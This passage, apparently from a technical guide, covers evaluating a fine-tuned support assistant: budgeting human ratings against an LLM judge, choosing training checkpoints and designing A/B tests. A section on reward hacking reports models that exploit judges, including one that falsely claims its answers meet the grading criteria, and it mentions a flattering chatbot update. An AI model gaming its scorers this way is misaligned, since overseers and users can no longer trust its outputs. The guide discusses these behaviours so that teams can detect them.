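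The 17% doesn't apply to human reviewers, because the labels came from GPT-5 and cost much less than human ratings. With the same variances and the shop's prices, the rule gives 3%, or 60 ratings for 2,000 requests.

The rule also gives a way to check the spending split without estimating ρ². At the cheapest mix, the labels' share of the spending equals calibration's share of the variance. In the 5% experiment, labels took 44% of the spending while calibration caused 90% of the variance, so the next dollar should have gone to labels. For the shop, ratings took 98% of the spending and calibration causes 96% of the variance, which is close to balanced.

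When P models share one set of human ratings, each extra prompt needs P judge verdicts, but each rating can be used for every model. The cheapest number of ratings per prompt therefore rises by a factor of √P. For the shop's 12 checkpoints and a judge with ρ² = 0.5, the shared set would contain about 310 ratings, compared with 12 × 89 = 1,068 for separate sets.

That saving depends on the judge making the same errors on every checkpoint, which the previous section gave good reasons to doubt. Checking this uses up much of the saving. Auditing the other 11 checkpoints with even 50 ratings each, the low end of Landesberg and Narayan's recommendation, would bring the total to 860 ratings.

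### When a judge can at most halve the ratings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for human ratings. Suppose the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives a good answer. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased way of combining the verdicts with human ratings can more than double the effective number of ratings. The team still needs at least half as many human ratings as it would without a judge, however many verdicts it buys.

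If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer is right 90% of the time. A judge that fails some answers but is no more accurate must make at least as many errors as there are bad answers. For every bad answer it catches, it must therefore wrongly fail at least one good answer, so at least half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong.

For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences. The first is the share of failed answers that are bad minus the share of passed answers that are bad. The second is the share of bad answers that the judge fails minus the share of good answers that it fails. If half of the "fail" verdicts are wrong, the first difference can't exceed 0.5. The second can't exceed 1, so ρ² is at most 0.5 for any such judge that does better than chance.

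The proof assumes that people rate a random sample and that the method treats all prompts alike. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give graded scores, provided the team uses prediction-powered inference. They also show that the limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many, the largest possible gain is 2/ε, so a judge with half the model's error rate could at most quadruple the value of the ratings.

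In tests on the MMLU exam and MT-Bench, the possible gain from pass/fail verdicts stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Graded scores raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, but the theorem applies equally to new ones.

The shop's judge agrees with people 81% of the time, which is above the assistant's 70% rate of good answers, so the limit doesn't apply. Even so, with a ρ² of 0.28, the gain is at most 1.4. In the earlier example, where 95% of the assistant's answers are good, the judge's 88.5% agreement is below the assistant's score, ρ² is only 0.11, and the gain is at most 1.12. The judge therefore saves fewer ratings as the assistant gets better, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

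The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues expect larger gains on such tasks, and where a team has plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Checkable rubrics and reference answers can make judging this much easier. To write the kettle reply, the assistant has to find and explain both refund steps, while a judge asked "Does the reply give 15 days as the maximum?" only has to compare two numbers.

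Suppose the assistant gets deadlines right 70% of the time, and the judge, when asked whether the deadline is right, correctly classifies 97% of right replies and 97% of wrong ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ratings, is 0.86. Each human rating combined with the judge's verdicts is worth up to seven human ratings alone, and the cheapest number of human ratings to buy for 2,000 judged requests is 35.

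That gain applies only to the question the judge can check. If reviewers rate whether the whole reply is acceptable, including its tone and usefulness, the judge's verdict on the deadline predicts only part of their rating, and ρ² is lower. The gain also disappears once the assistant gets nearly every deadline right. If it gets 99% of them right, a judge that is 97% accurate makes more mistakes than the assistant, and ρ² drops to 0.23. By then the shop may care more about finding the remaining errors than about estimating their frequency to within a percentage point.

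### Spending more where the judge is weak

So far, every answer has had the same chance of a human rating. A team can get the same precision with fewer ratings by sampling more of the answers whose human ratings the judge predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, half of 1,000 answers belong to a group where ρ² is 0.8 and half to a group where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings without the judge takes 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101.

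The best split saves few ratings, and a bad one can waste many more. A split of 150 ratings in the group that the judge predicts well and 45 in the other needs 195 ratings for the same precision. Across Kim's examples, the best split saved up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3. The shop should rate refund replies separately because they matter more, whether or not this saves ratings.

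Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the idea to individual answers. Under their rule, the chance that a person rates an answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a cutoff above which people rate every answer. The estimate then weights the ratings to correct for their unequal chances of selection.

In a test on Chatbot Arena comparisons, this rule reached a typical error of 5 points at about 40% of the cost of using expensive ratings alone. But the "expensive" rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had already tuned the rule on comparisons between other models. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing individually which answers to have rated was only slightly better than rating a fixed share at random. The judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor to identify its errors.

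Without earlier data, the researchers began by buying expensive ratings for 200 answers to learn where the judge was weak. The shop needs only 89 to 143 ratings per checkpoint, so learning the rule would cost more than it could save. The method makes more sense for a team that evaluates new versions every week and can reuse what it learned from the previous version.

Two other methods distribute the judge calls instead of the human ratings. Saha and colleagues call one judge repeatedly, with more calls for answers whose scores vary most. This reached the same worst-case error with almost half as many calls as the alternatives. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers several judges with different prices and proves that, for each answer, it is enough to use the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge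 costs 1 cent per call with a variance of 0.2 and another costs 4 cents with a variance of 0.1, four calls to the first cost the same as one call to the second and give a more precise score.

Both methods assume that a judge's scores are right on average, so they reduce noise but not bias. At a cent per verdict, halving the judge calls on 2,000 answers would save the shop $10, the price of two human ratings.

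### Testing the rules of thumb

Practitioners usually recommend a fixed number or percentage of labels. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human ratings for each version under comparison and does not compute corrected statistics with fewer than 15. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, with 40 to 45% of them reserved for a final test of the judge. Landesberg and Narayan describe labelling 5 to 25% of the answers, and suggest labelling 25% of a first batch of 2,000 in a new subject area.

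The table applies these rules to one of the shop's checkpoints, with 2,000 verdicts, a judge with ρ² = 0.5 and a pass rate of 60%.

| Rule | Human ratings | Equivalent ratings alone | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arawjo's minimum | 30 | 59 | ±12 points |
| *AI Evals*, final test set | 40 to 90 | 78 to 172 | ±11 to ±7 points |
| Cheapest ratio | 89 | 170 | ±7 points |
| Landesberg and Narayan, 5% | 100 | 190 | ±7 points |
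| Landesberg and Narayan, 25% | 500 | 800 | ±3 points |

The 5% rule is almost exactly right for the shop, but largely by coincidence, since it came from an experiment with a very different price ratio. The 25% rule costs $2,500 in ratings, which is a lot for one routine checkpoint but reasonable for a first batch, because it also gives a good estimate of ρ² for planning later batches. Arawjo's 30 ratings are enough for the statistics to work, but rarely enough to decide between similar versions.

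*AI Evals* has a different purpose, to check whether the judge recognises a particular failure, so it recommends a test set with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails where possible. If only 3% of replies have the failure, finding 30 fails at random would take about 1,000 ratings. The team therefore has to search for fails and use a separate random sample to estimate the pass rate. Even 40 fails give only a rough estimate of the judge's specificity, with a margin of ±15 points if the true value is 60%.

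Choosing the margin of error first is safer than rating a fixed percentage of requests, because no percentage suits every project. Five percent of 200 requests is 10 ratings, below Arawjo's floor, while 5% of 100,000 requests is 5,000 ratings, which would cost $25,000 and give far more precision than most decisions need. For a margin of ±5 points at a 60% pass rate, the shop would need about 370 ratings without a judge, 280 with its current judge and 203 with a judge whose ρ² is 0.5.

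## Evaluating and choosing training checkpoints

Rating 89 answers from each of the shop's 12 checkpoints would cost $5,340, although the team will keep only one checkpoint. It makes sense to eliminate the weak checkpoints with cheaper scores first, as long as doing so doesn't also eliminate the best one. Validation loss is the cheapest of these scores.

### Why loss can rise while answers improve

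In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a larger model's searches as examples. They tracked validation loss on 818 held-out tasks and tested the checkpoint from each epoch on 3,000 other questions. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

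Held-out loss can rise even as a model's answers improve. One reason is that repeated training on the same examples makes a model more confident, including when it is wrong. Suppose ten held-out replies each contain a refund deadline. An early checkpoint always gives the correct number a probability of 0.45 and a wrong number 0.55. Its average loss on those tokens is 0.80, and if it always writes the most probable number, it gets all ten wrong. A later checkpoint gives the correct number a probability of 0.95 in eight replies and 0.01 in the other two. Its average loss is higher, at 0.96, but it gets eight deadlines right.

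Loss also measures how well a model continues the reference text, but in use the model continues text it wrote itself. For example, an agent that starts with a poor search has to recover from it, and the reference conversations may contain no examples of this. Two checkpoints with the same loss can therefore behave very differently after their first mistake.

In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger agent to use search tools to answer questions about images. They compared three edited versions of the training conversations, and in all three the loss was lowest around step 600 and then rose. With the version that only removed dead-end searches, accuracy peaked at 50.0% at step 600 and fell to 45.1% by the last step. With the two versions that also merged related searches, accuracy kept rising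 until the end. Those rises were only 0.4 and 0.7 points on about 1,100 questions and could easily be chance, but the 4.9-point fall is less likely to be. Running the full agent took so many resources that the researchers tested only four checkpoints per version.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, concludes that selection by loss is sound within a recipe. It compared runs that shared a model, dataset and tuning method, and in every such group, lower loss went with higher quality scores from LLM judges. Loss may be better at ranking separate runs than at ranking checkpoints within one run, where the model's confidence keeps growing.

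### How much careful selection gains

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared several selection rules with keeping the last checkpoint. Its main analysis covered 60 maths training runs in 19 configurations, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The researchers applied each rule to up to about 310 validation examples to choose a checkpoint, then tested it on a separate set of 1,319 school word problems or 500 competition problems.

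The first rule picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and the second picked the one with the most correct answers. The third, which needed no reference answers, found the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints and picked the checkpoint that gave those answers most often. The table shows differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

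| Selection rule | Against lowest loss | Against the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Most correct answers | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Most agreement between checkpoints | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |

Both answer-based rules beat selection by loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data. Counting correct answers picked a better checkpoint than the last one in 9 of the 19 configurations and a worse one in 10. Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples improved the answer-based rules by about 0.3 points but barely changed selection by loss.

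The researchers repeated the test on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, fixing the procedure before training began. With 1,024 validation questions, the answer-based rules scored 1.05 and 1.08 points higher than choosing by loss. Their gains over the last checkpoint were 0.09 and 0.12 points, and both intervals again included zero. In a further test with 1,024 school maths questions, counting correct answers gained 0.35 points over the last checkpoint, with a wider interval of −0.36 to 1.34.

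The Wikipedia agent fits this pattern. Across the 12 runs trained on complete demonstrations, the last checkpoint scored on average only 0.3 points below the best. Neighbouring checkpoints often differed by less than their margins of error, which were about ±1.8 points.

The last checkpoint probably did well in the maths runs because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, shrank towards zero by the end. The final steps changed the model very little. A run that stops early, or keeps a high learning rate throughout, may end on a worse checkpoint. The maths runs also used only about 2,700 training examples each and had exact answers that a program could check, so the tests wouldn't have shown a decline in tone or instruction-following. For a supervised support assistant, the last checkpoint is a sensible default, but it is worth testing against an earlier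 one because the image agent's score fell by 4.9 points.

### Choosing and reporting on the same questions

The highest score among several checkpoints is usually too high, because a checkpoint can come first partly because the test questions happened to suit it, not only because it is good. Chang and colleagues measured this effect by splitting each set of test questions in half and picking the most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

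The inflation grows with the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. If k checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with standard error s, the highest score will be too high by c × s on average, where c is 0.85 for three checkpoints and 1.63 for 12. Suppose all 12 of the shop's checkpoints give 70% good answers, and the team scores each with its own sample of 89 human ratings and 2,000 judge verdicts. If the judge's verdicts explain half the variance in the ratings (ρ² = 0.5), the standard error is 3.5 points. The winner will then score about 76% on average, so the shop would expect a clear improvement over the version in service but get none.

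The problem also affects comparisons between training methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the same four benchmarks to choose their image agent's checkpoints and to report its results. Their best version scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but they tested four checkpoints of that version and only one of the ordinary model. Both scores came from step 600, which makes the comparison fairer, but testing more checkpoints could still account for part of the lead.

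The remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of requests and report its results on another. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* did this, choosing on the 3,000 questions and reporting results on 7,405 others. If the shop split its 2,000 requests in half, the standard errors in the comparison used for choosing would be about 41% larger. Since customers send new requests every day, it would do better to use all 2,000 for choosing and draw the reporting set from later requests. The team should fix its choice before looking at the new results. If it picks another checkpoint because the first did badly on the reporting set, it has used that set for selection and needs a fresh one for reporting.

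### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate fixed answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead reward outputs that a reward model or judge rates highly, and the last checkpoint has had the most time to learn that scorer's faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Training raises the total, so once real improvements become hard to find, the model may raise its score most easily by producing more of what the judge wrongly rewards.

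Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the standard result. They trained models against one reward model and used another, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The training reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the gold reward at first grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give an answer. If d is its square root, the fitted curve for the gain in true reward is

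R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. If the curve holds that far out, a model that reaches this point has lost everything it gained. A team can't use the formula to decide when to stop, because estimating α and β requires the true reward it is trying to predict.

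Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard and found that win rates followed the same curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the model has seen the whole preference dataset once, so a team that saves checkpoints only at the end of each epoch may miss the best one. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

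### Recent measurements with LLM judges

LLM judges can fail in the same way as reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges all reached near-maximum scores from their own judge. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the same models, its scores indicated severe exploitation if the training judge gave verdicts without reasoning, but rising quality if the judge reasoned first. With the reasoning judges, the larger model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The models may have become much better at that point, or they may have found something that both judges overrate. Only human ratings could show which happened.

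In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model picked up one such trick during reinforcement learning. It increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when they omitted the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The answers averaged 0.83 on the original rubric. When an LLM regraded them and had to quote supporting text for each criterion, the average fell to 0.42. A support assistant could learn to end its replies with "This covers the full refund timeline" without giving the timeline.

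Testing on new prompts with the same judge won't detect these tricks, because they work on new prompts too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing checkpoints by the training judge's scores on held-out examples. Those scores can show that the improvement extends beyond the training prompts, but the paper acknowledges that it has no measurements of how well the judge agrees with people or other judges.

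A second judge gives a better warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the model every 20 training steps on unfamiliar prompts and grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is that the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise. A constant bias in either judge can't cause this, but a bias that depends on the answers can. For example, if the second judge scores long replies lower and the replies are getting longer, its scores may fall even though the replies are improving. A widening gap is therefore a reason to get human ratings of answers from before and after the scores diverge.

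### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising length during training can counter a judge's preference for long answers, but it can also make the model less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* on Llama 3.2 3B, with four runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that checked only that would have missed the damage. The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, which is strong evidence that the penalty was the cause.

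This is probably because qualifications add words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. For the shop, "You'll have the money within 5 days" is shorter than "We approve refunds within 5 days, and the bank can take up to 10 more", so a length penalty could train the assistant to make the same mistake as in the kettle reply.

Regrading stored answers with a corrected reward isn't enough to show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can give identical results on a fixed set of answers, even when the evaluator knows each answer's true quality. They recommend generating new answers with the trained model and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without pushing the model toward another.

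### Choosing from the training log

Reinforcement learning already produces and scores thousands of answers, so a team could try to choose a checkpoint without running new tests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, ranked the questions from the 100 training steps before each checkpoint by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log probability of its own answers. They then averaged the reward on the most uncertain 3% to 10% of questions, reasoning that good checkpoints differ most from mediocre ones on hard questions.

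The method was tested after training on three maths datasets, with 12 comparisons for each dataset, and had the best or joint-best result in 6, 9 and 5 of them respectively. The alternatives included choosing by reward on separate validation questions and keeping the last checkpoint. The evidence is thin because the models had at most about a billion parameters, one of the four tests had only 50 questions, and the researchers used another of the tests to choose the percentage of questions. With eight questions per step, 3% of the window is only 24 questions.

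The log also contains only the reward the model trained on. If that reward comes from a flawed judge, the method will favour checkpoints that exploit the flaw on hard questions. The method is better suited to maths, where a program can check the answers, than to support replies. The shop could use it to decide which checkpoints to test first.

### A staged schedule

These results suggest testing many checkpoints cheaply and few of them expensively.

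| Stage | Checkpoints | What the team does | Shop's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | All 12 | Rejects broken formats, wrong refund amounts and lost general abilities | Almost nothing |
| LLM judge | All 12 | Grades 2,000 answers from each and picks finalists | $240 |
| Human review | Three | Collects 356 ratings for each and reads some conversations | $5,340 |
| A/B test | One | Compares it with the version in service | Time and customer exposure |

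The first three stages cost $5,580. Split equally among the 12 checkpoints, the same money would buy 89 human ratings and 2,000 verdicts for each, which is the cheapest ratio of ratings to verdicts when ρ² is 0.5. At a 70% pass rate, the staged plan gives each finalist a margin of about ±4 points, while the equal split gives every checkpoint about ±7. If the finalists are equally good, the highest of their three human-corrected scores will be about 1.6 points too high on average, compared with 5.7 points for the highest of 12 under the equal split.

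Even 356 ratings are too few to separate very similar finalists. If reviewers rate the same requests for two finalists, and the ratings differ about as much as the automatic scores in the earlier paired example, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 7 points. Human review at this stage mainly helps the team find a finalist that the judge badly overrated. If two finalists remain close, the team can reasonably keep the one that lost fewer general abilities or writes shorter replies.

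Grading every checkpoint makes sense when each verdict costs a cent. A team that has 100 checkpoints, or whose agent takes minutes to finish each task, should test every third or fourth checkpoint first and then test those around the best ones. This loses little when neighbouring checkpoints perform almost the same. Some companies also choose checkpoints by predicted user engagement. How well this works depends on how accurately offline scores predict A/B results.

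### When the judge eliminates the best checkpoint

The staged plan's one serious weakness is that reviewers never see the checkpoints that the judge rejects. The judge's specificity could fall during reinforcement learning, as the earlier coding-agent results suggest, even if it still passes 90% of good answers.

| Checkpoint | Truly good answers | Judge's specificity | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
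| 7 | 76% | 0.60 | 78.0% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.50 | 79.2% |
| 11 | 72% | 0.45 | 80.2% |
| 12 | 70% | 0.40 | 81.0% |

The judge ranks these four checkpoints in reverse order of quality. If it scores the other eight lower, the finalists will be checkpoints 10, 11 and 12. Reviewers will correctly choose checkpoint 10 from those three, but even with more ratings they won't discover that checkpoint 7 was 3 points better, because it isn't among the finalists.

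The shop could guard against this by collecting a few human ratings for every checkpoint, as an audit, before choosing finalists. The next table keeps the total cost at $5,580 and assumes ρ² = 0.5. The ratings for each finalist include those from the audit.

| Audit of each checkpoint | Audit cost | Ratings per finalist | Finalist's margin | Judge error with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
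| None | $0 | 356 | ±3.7 points | None |
| 20 ratings | $1,200 | 296 | ±4.0 points | 20 points |
| 50 ratings | $3,000 | 206 | ±4.6 points | 13 points |

The audit of 20 ratings reduces precision only slightly, but it would detect only a disastrous failure of the judge. Even 50 ratings could easily miss the problem in the example, where the judge overrates checkpoint 7 by 2 points and checkpoint 12 by 11. If the team mainly wants to know whether the judge has become more lenient during training, it can rate 100 answers from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. This costs $1,000 and detects a change of about 13 points as reliably as the $3,000 audit detects an error of that size in a single checkpoint.

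A cheaper precaution is to reserve one of the three finalist places for a checkpoint that the main judge didn't choose. After supervised fine-tuning, that could be the last checkpoint. After preference or reinforcement training, it should be an earlier one, ideally the one that a second judge from another model family scores highest. Running the second judge would cost another $240. If checkpoint 7 replaced checkpoint 10 in the example, checkpoint 7 would rank ahead of checkpoint 11 about nine times in ten with 356 ratings each.

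## A/B tests and how well offline scores predict them

Even if human reviewers accept more of checkpoint 7's replies to stored requests, the shop doesn't yet know whether checkpoint 7 will leave customers with fewer problems. To find out, the shop can give checkpoint 7 to some customers and the current version to the others.

### Designing the test

A program assigns each customer to one version at random, usually by turning the customer's ID into a number, so that a returning customer always gets the same version. If it assigned each message separately, a complaint could count against the wrong version. For example, a customer who got the answer "5 days" from checkpoint 7 might come back to complain on day six and reach the old version.

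The team chooses a primary outcome before the test starts. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a support agent, where a customer's request counts as resolved only if the customer does not go on to a human or contact support again within seven days.

The number of customers depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Miller's formula for planning offline tests works here too, except that each version now has its own customers, so the variance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of requests resolved. For the same 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, the team needs n customers, where

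n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p)/δ² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ² per version.

The table applies this to the shop's 70% resolution rate and assumes that 5,000 customers write in each week, split equally.

| True gain | Customers per version | Whole weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 54 |
| 1 point (70% to 71%) | 33,600 | 14 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1,344 | 1 |

The shop then has to wait another seven days to count repeat contacts from the last customers. Giving checkpoint 7 to only 10% of customers would limit the damage if it is bad, but the test would take longer because it would need about 187,000 customers in total, instead of 67,200, to detect a 1-point gain.

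Suppose the test runs to its planned end and the two versions resolve 70.0% and 71.2% of requests. The standard error of the difference is 0.35 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 1.9 points. Before trusting this result, the team should check the group sizes. If one group has 34,200 customers and the other 33,000, the mismatch is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing before it records some conversations, for example, and the missing ones are probably not typical. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* treats experiments with such a mismatch as invalid.

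The team also needs guardrail metrics, which measure outcomes that the change isn't meant to improve but must not make worse. Spotify requires every experiment to monitor both global guardrails, such as app stability, and local ones for the feature under test, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). The shop might monitor formal complaints, refund costs and response times.

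For each guardrail, the team should decide in advance how large a deterioration would matter. If complaints rise from 2.0% to 2.1% of customers, the interval for the change runs from about −0.1 to +0.3 points. That is reassuring if the shop can tolerate a rise of 0.5 points, but not if its limit is 0.2. Adding guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of signalling harm when there is none, 22% of harmless changes would set off at least one.

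### Earlier data, early looks and novelty

Fourteen weeks is a long time to wait for one point. Customers differ in ways that have nothing to do with the new version, and data from before the test can remove some of that variation. If X is a customer's earlier behaviour, the team replaces the outcome Y with

Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X).

Random assignment makes X about the same in both groups, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. Rydberg says that this method, called CUPED, can cut the required sample by about half, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. That is plausible for a music service whose users listen every day. Many of the shop's customers have never contacted support before, so its correlation may be lower. With a correlation of 0.3, the required sample falls by only 9%,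 from 33,600 to about 30,600 per version. The shop could also have a language model predict from the opening message how hard a request will be to resolve, and use that prediction as X. The customer writes the message before seeing any reply, so neither version can influence it.

Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good produces false winners. If two versions are equally good and the team tests for significance once, at the end, it will find a significant difference 5% of the time. If it looks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will find one 14% of the time, and with ten looks 19%. Sequential tests allow repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The shop could use one to check its guardrails every day and stop a harmful version early, while testing the primary outcome only at the planned end. Switching to Bayesian statistics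 doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Spotify argued in September 2026 that the Bayesian options in commercial testing tools often lead to practice no better than stopping at the first good result.

Some effects are real but temporary. Rydberg describes features that users try because they are new and abandon within weeks. A team can check for this pattern by plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first saw the change. Novelty is probably a smaller problem for the shop than for a chatbot people use daily, since few customers write in often enough for it to wear off.

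### What only live customers can show

Offline test sets consist of past requests that someone selected, so they can miss inputs that a live test would include, such as a pasted courier tracking page, a question about a product launched yesterday or a message containing only "??". *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends confirming offline winners on live traffic because a fix can do well on a curated dataset and still fail on unusual documents.

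A live test also captures properties that don't appear in the text of an answer, such as speed. Photoroom's *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* reports that a model that does 90% of the job three times faster usually brings a better conversion rate. The company gives no figures for this, but it routinely runs such tests, comparing how many users export an image, how long they take and how many pay. A judge that reads only the finished answers would prefer the slower model's better answer, because it doesn't see how long each one took.

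The other main advantage of a live test is that it records behaviour over several days, such as repeat contacts, even if nobody anticipated the error that causes it.

An A/B test can easily miss rare harms. If checkpoint 7 gives dangerous advice to one customer in 100,000, a group of 33,600 has a 29% chance of containing at least one case, and the team would still have to notice it. Showing that a harm had doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would take about 240,000 customers per version. Reviewers who deliberately write difficult prompts can find such failures with much less effort.

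A/B tests can miss harms that build slowly. A shop's customers may lose trust over a year of small disappointments, and a four-week test will record very little of that. The comparison is also unreliable when one group affects the other. In the earlier example of an assistant that gives a discount to anyone who complains, customers in the control group would hear about the discounts and start complaining too, so the difference between the groups would understate the cost.

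Users may like a version that is bad for them, as they did with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. A larger A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely, but not the harm.

### How often changes succeed at Spotify

Most changes that teams A/B test don't turn out to be improvements. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, published in May 2026, reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with a positive result that ships. About 64% produce what Spotify calls learning, which means the test is valid and either finds an improvement, finds a regression or has enough users to show there was no effect of the expected size. The rest are mostly invalid, too small or stopped early.

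Teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent regressions in secondary metrics, such as shorter sessions, more crashes or lower retention. According to Spotify, no offline evaluation had flagged those regressions. This is the best available argument for guardrails, but the figure is imprecise. Rydberg's account of the same 42% also includes changes that failed to improve their target, and some rollbacks are probably false alarms because each experiment monitors many metrics.

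Spotify's 12% is also not a forecast for a fine-tuned support assistant. It comes from the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, on a product that teams have been refining for years. Many of the changes were technical upgrades that nobody expected users to like better. A shop replacing a mediocre assistant has more room to improve.

Checking A/B test results early is more harmful when few changes succeed. Suppose one change in ten is a real improvement, the other nine have no effect, and a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time. In 1,000 tests, the team will find 80 real winners and about 22 false ones, so roughly a fifth of its apparent winners do nothing. If the team checks each test five times and stops at the first significant result, the false winners rise to about 64, or around 40% of all apparent winners.

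### Verifying and validating

Testing capacity is scarce even at Spotify, where teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile home screen alone. Testing a version that was never going to work takes up capacity that a better version could have used. In *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, Schultzberg and Ottens (2024) propose breaking success down into conditions a change must meet and checking the easiest ones first, so that teams can drop weak ideas early.

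Spotify applies the distinction between verification and validation to LLM judges. Verification checks that the output meets a quality standard, which offline evaluation can do. Validation checks that users respond as the team predicted, which requires an experiment. For the shop, verification would check that the reply gives 15 days as the maximum, and validation would check that customers who get this reply don't write in again. A checkpoint that fails verification needs no test on customers, but one that passes may still fail validation, perhaps because customers stop reading before they reach the deadline.

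The distinction is useful, but it assumes that the team has verified something that matters. Offline scores can also miss real improvements. Spotify cites the coding company Qodo, whose evaluations showed no improvement when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, even though the model had become much better at longer tasks. A funnel built on those evaluations would have discarded a better model. Spotify therefore recommends running the judge on the conversations from each A/B test afterwards to check whether it prefers the version that did better with users.

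### When an offline gain predicts an online one

A team that collects enough of these pairs might be able to skip some tests. According to Schultzberg, the team would need to know whether changes that raise the offline score also tend to raise the online outcome. Agreement between a judge and human raters doesn't establish this, because it concerns single answers rather than changes. Medical researchers have the same problem with laboratory measurements, since a measurement may predict which patients live longer even when a drug that improves it has no effect on survival.

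The evidence has to come from earlier changes of the same kind, each with an offline and an online result. If both effects follow a normal distribution, a new change with a measured offline gain of x has an expected online gain of

m(x) = μ_Y + [C/(V + σ²)](x − μ_S),

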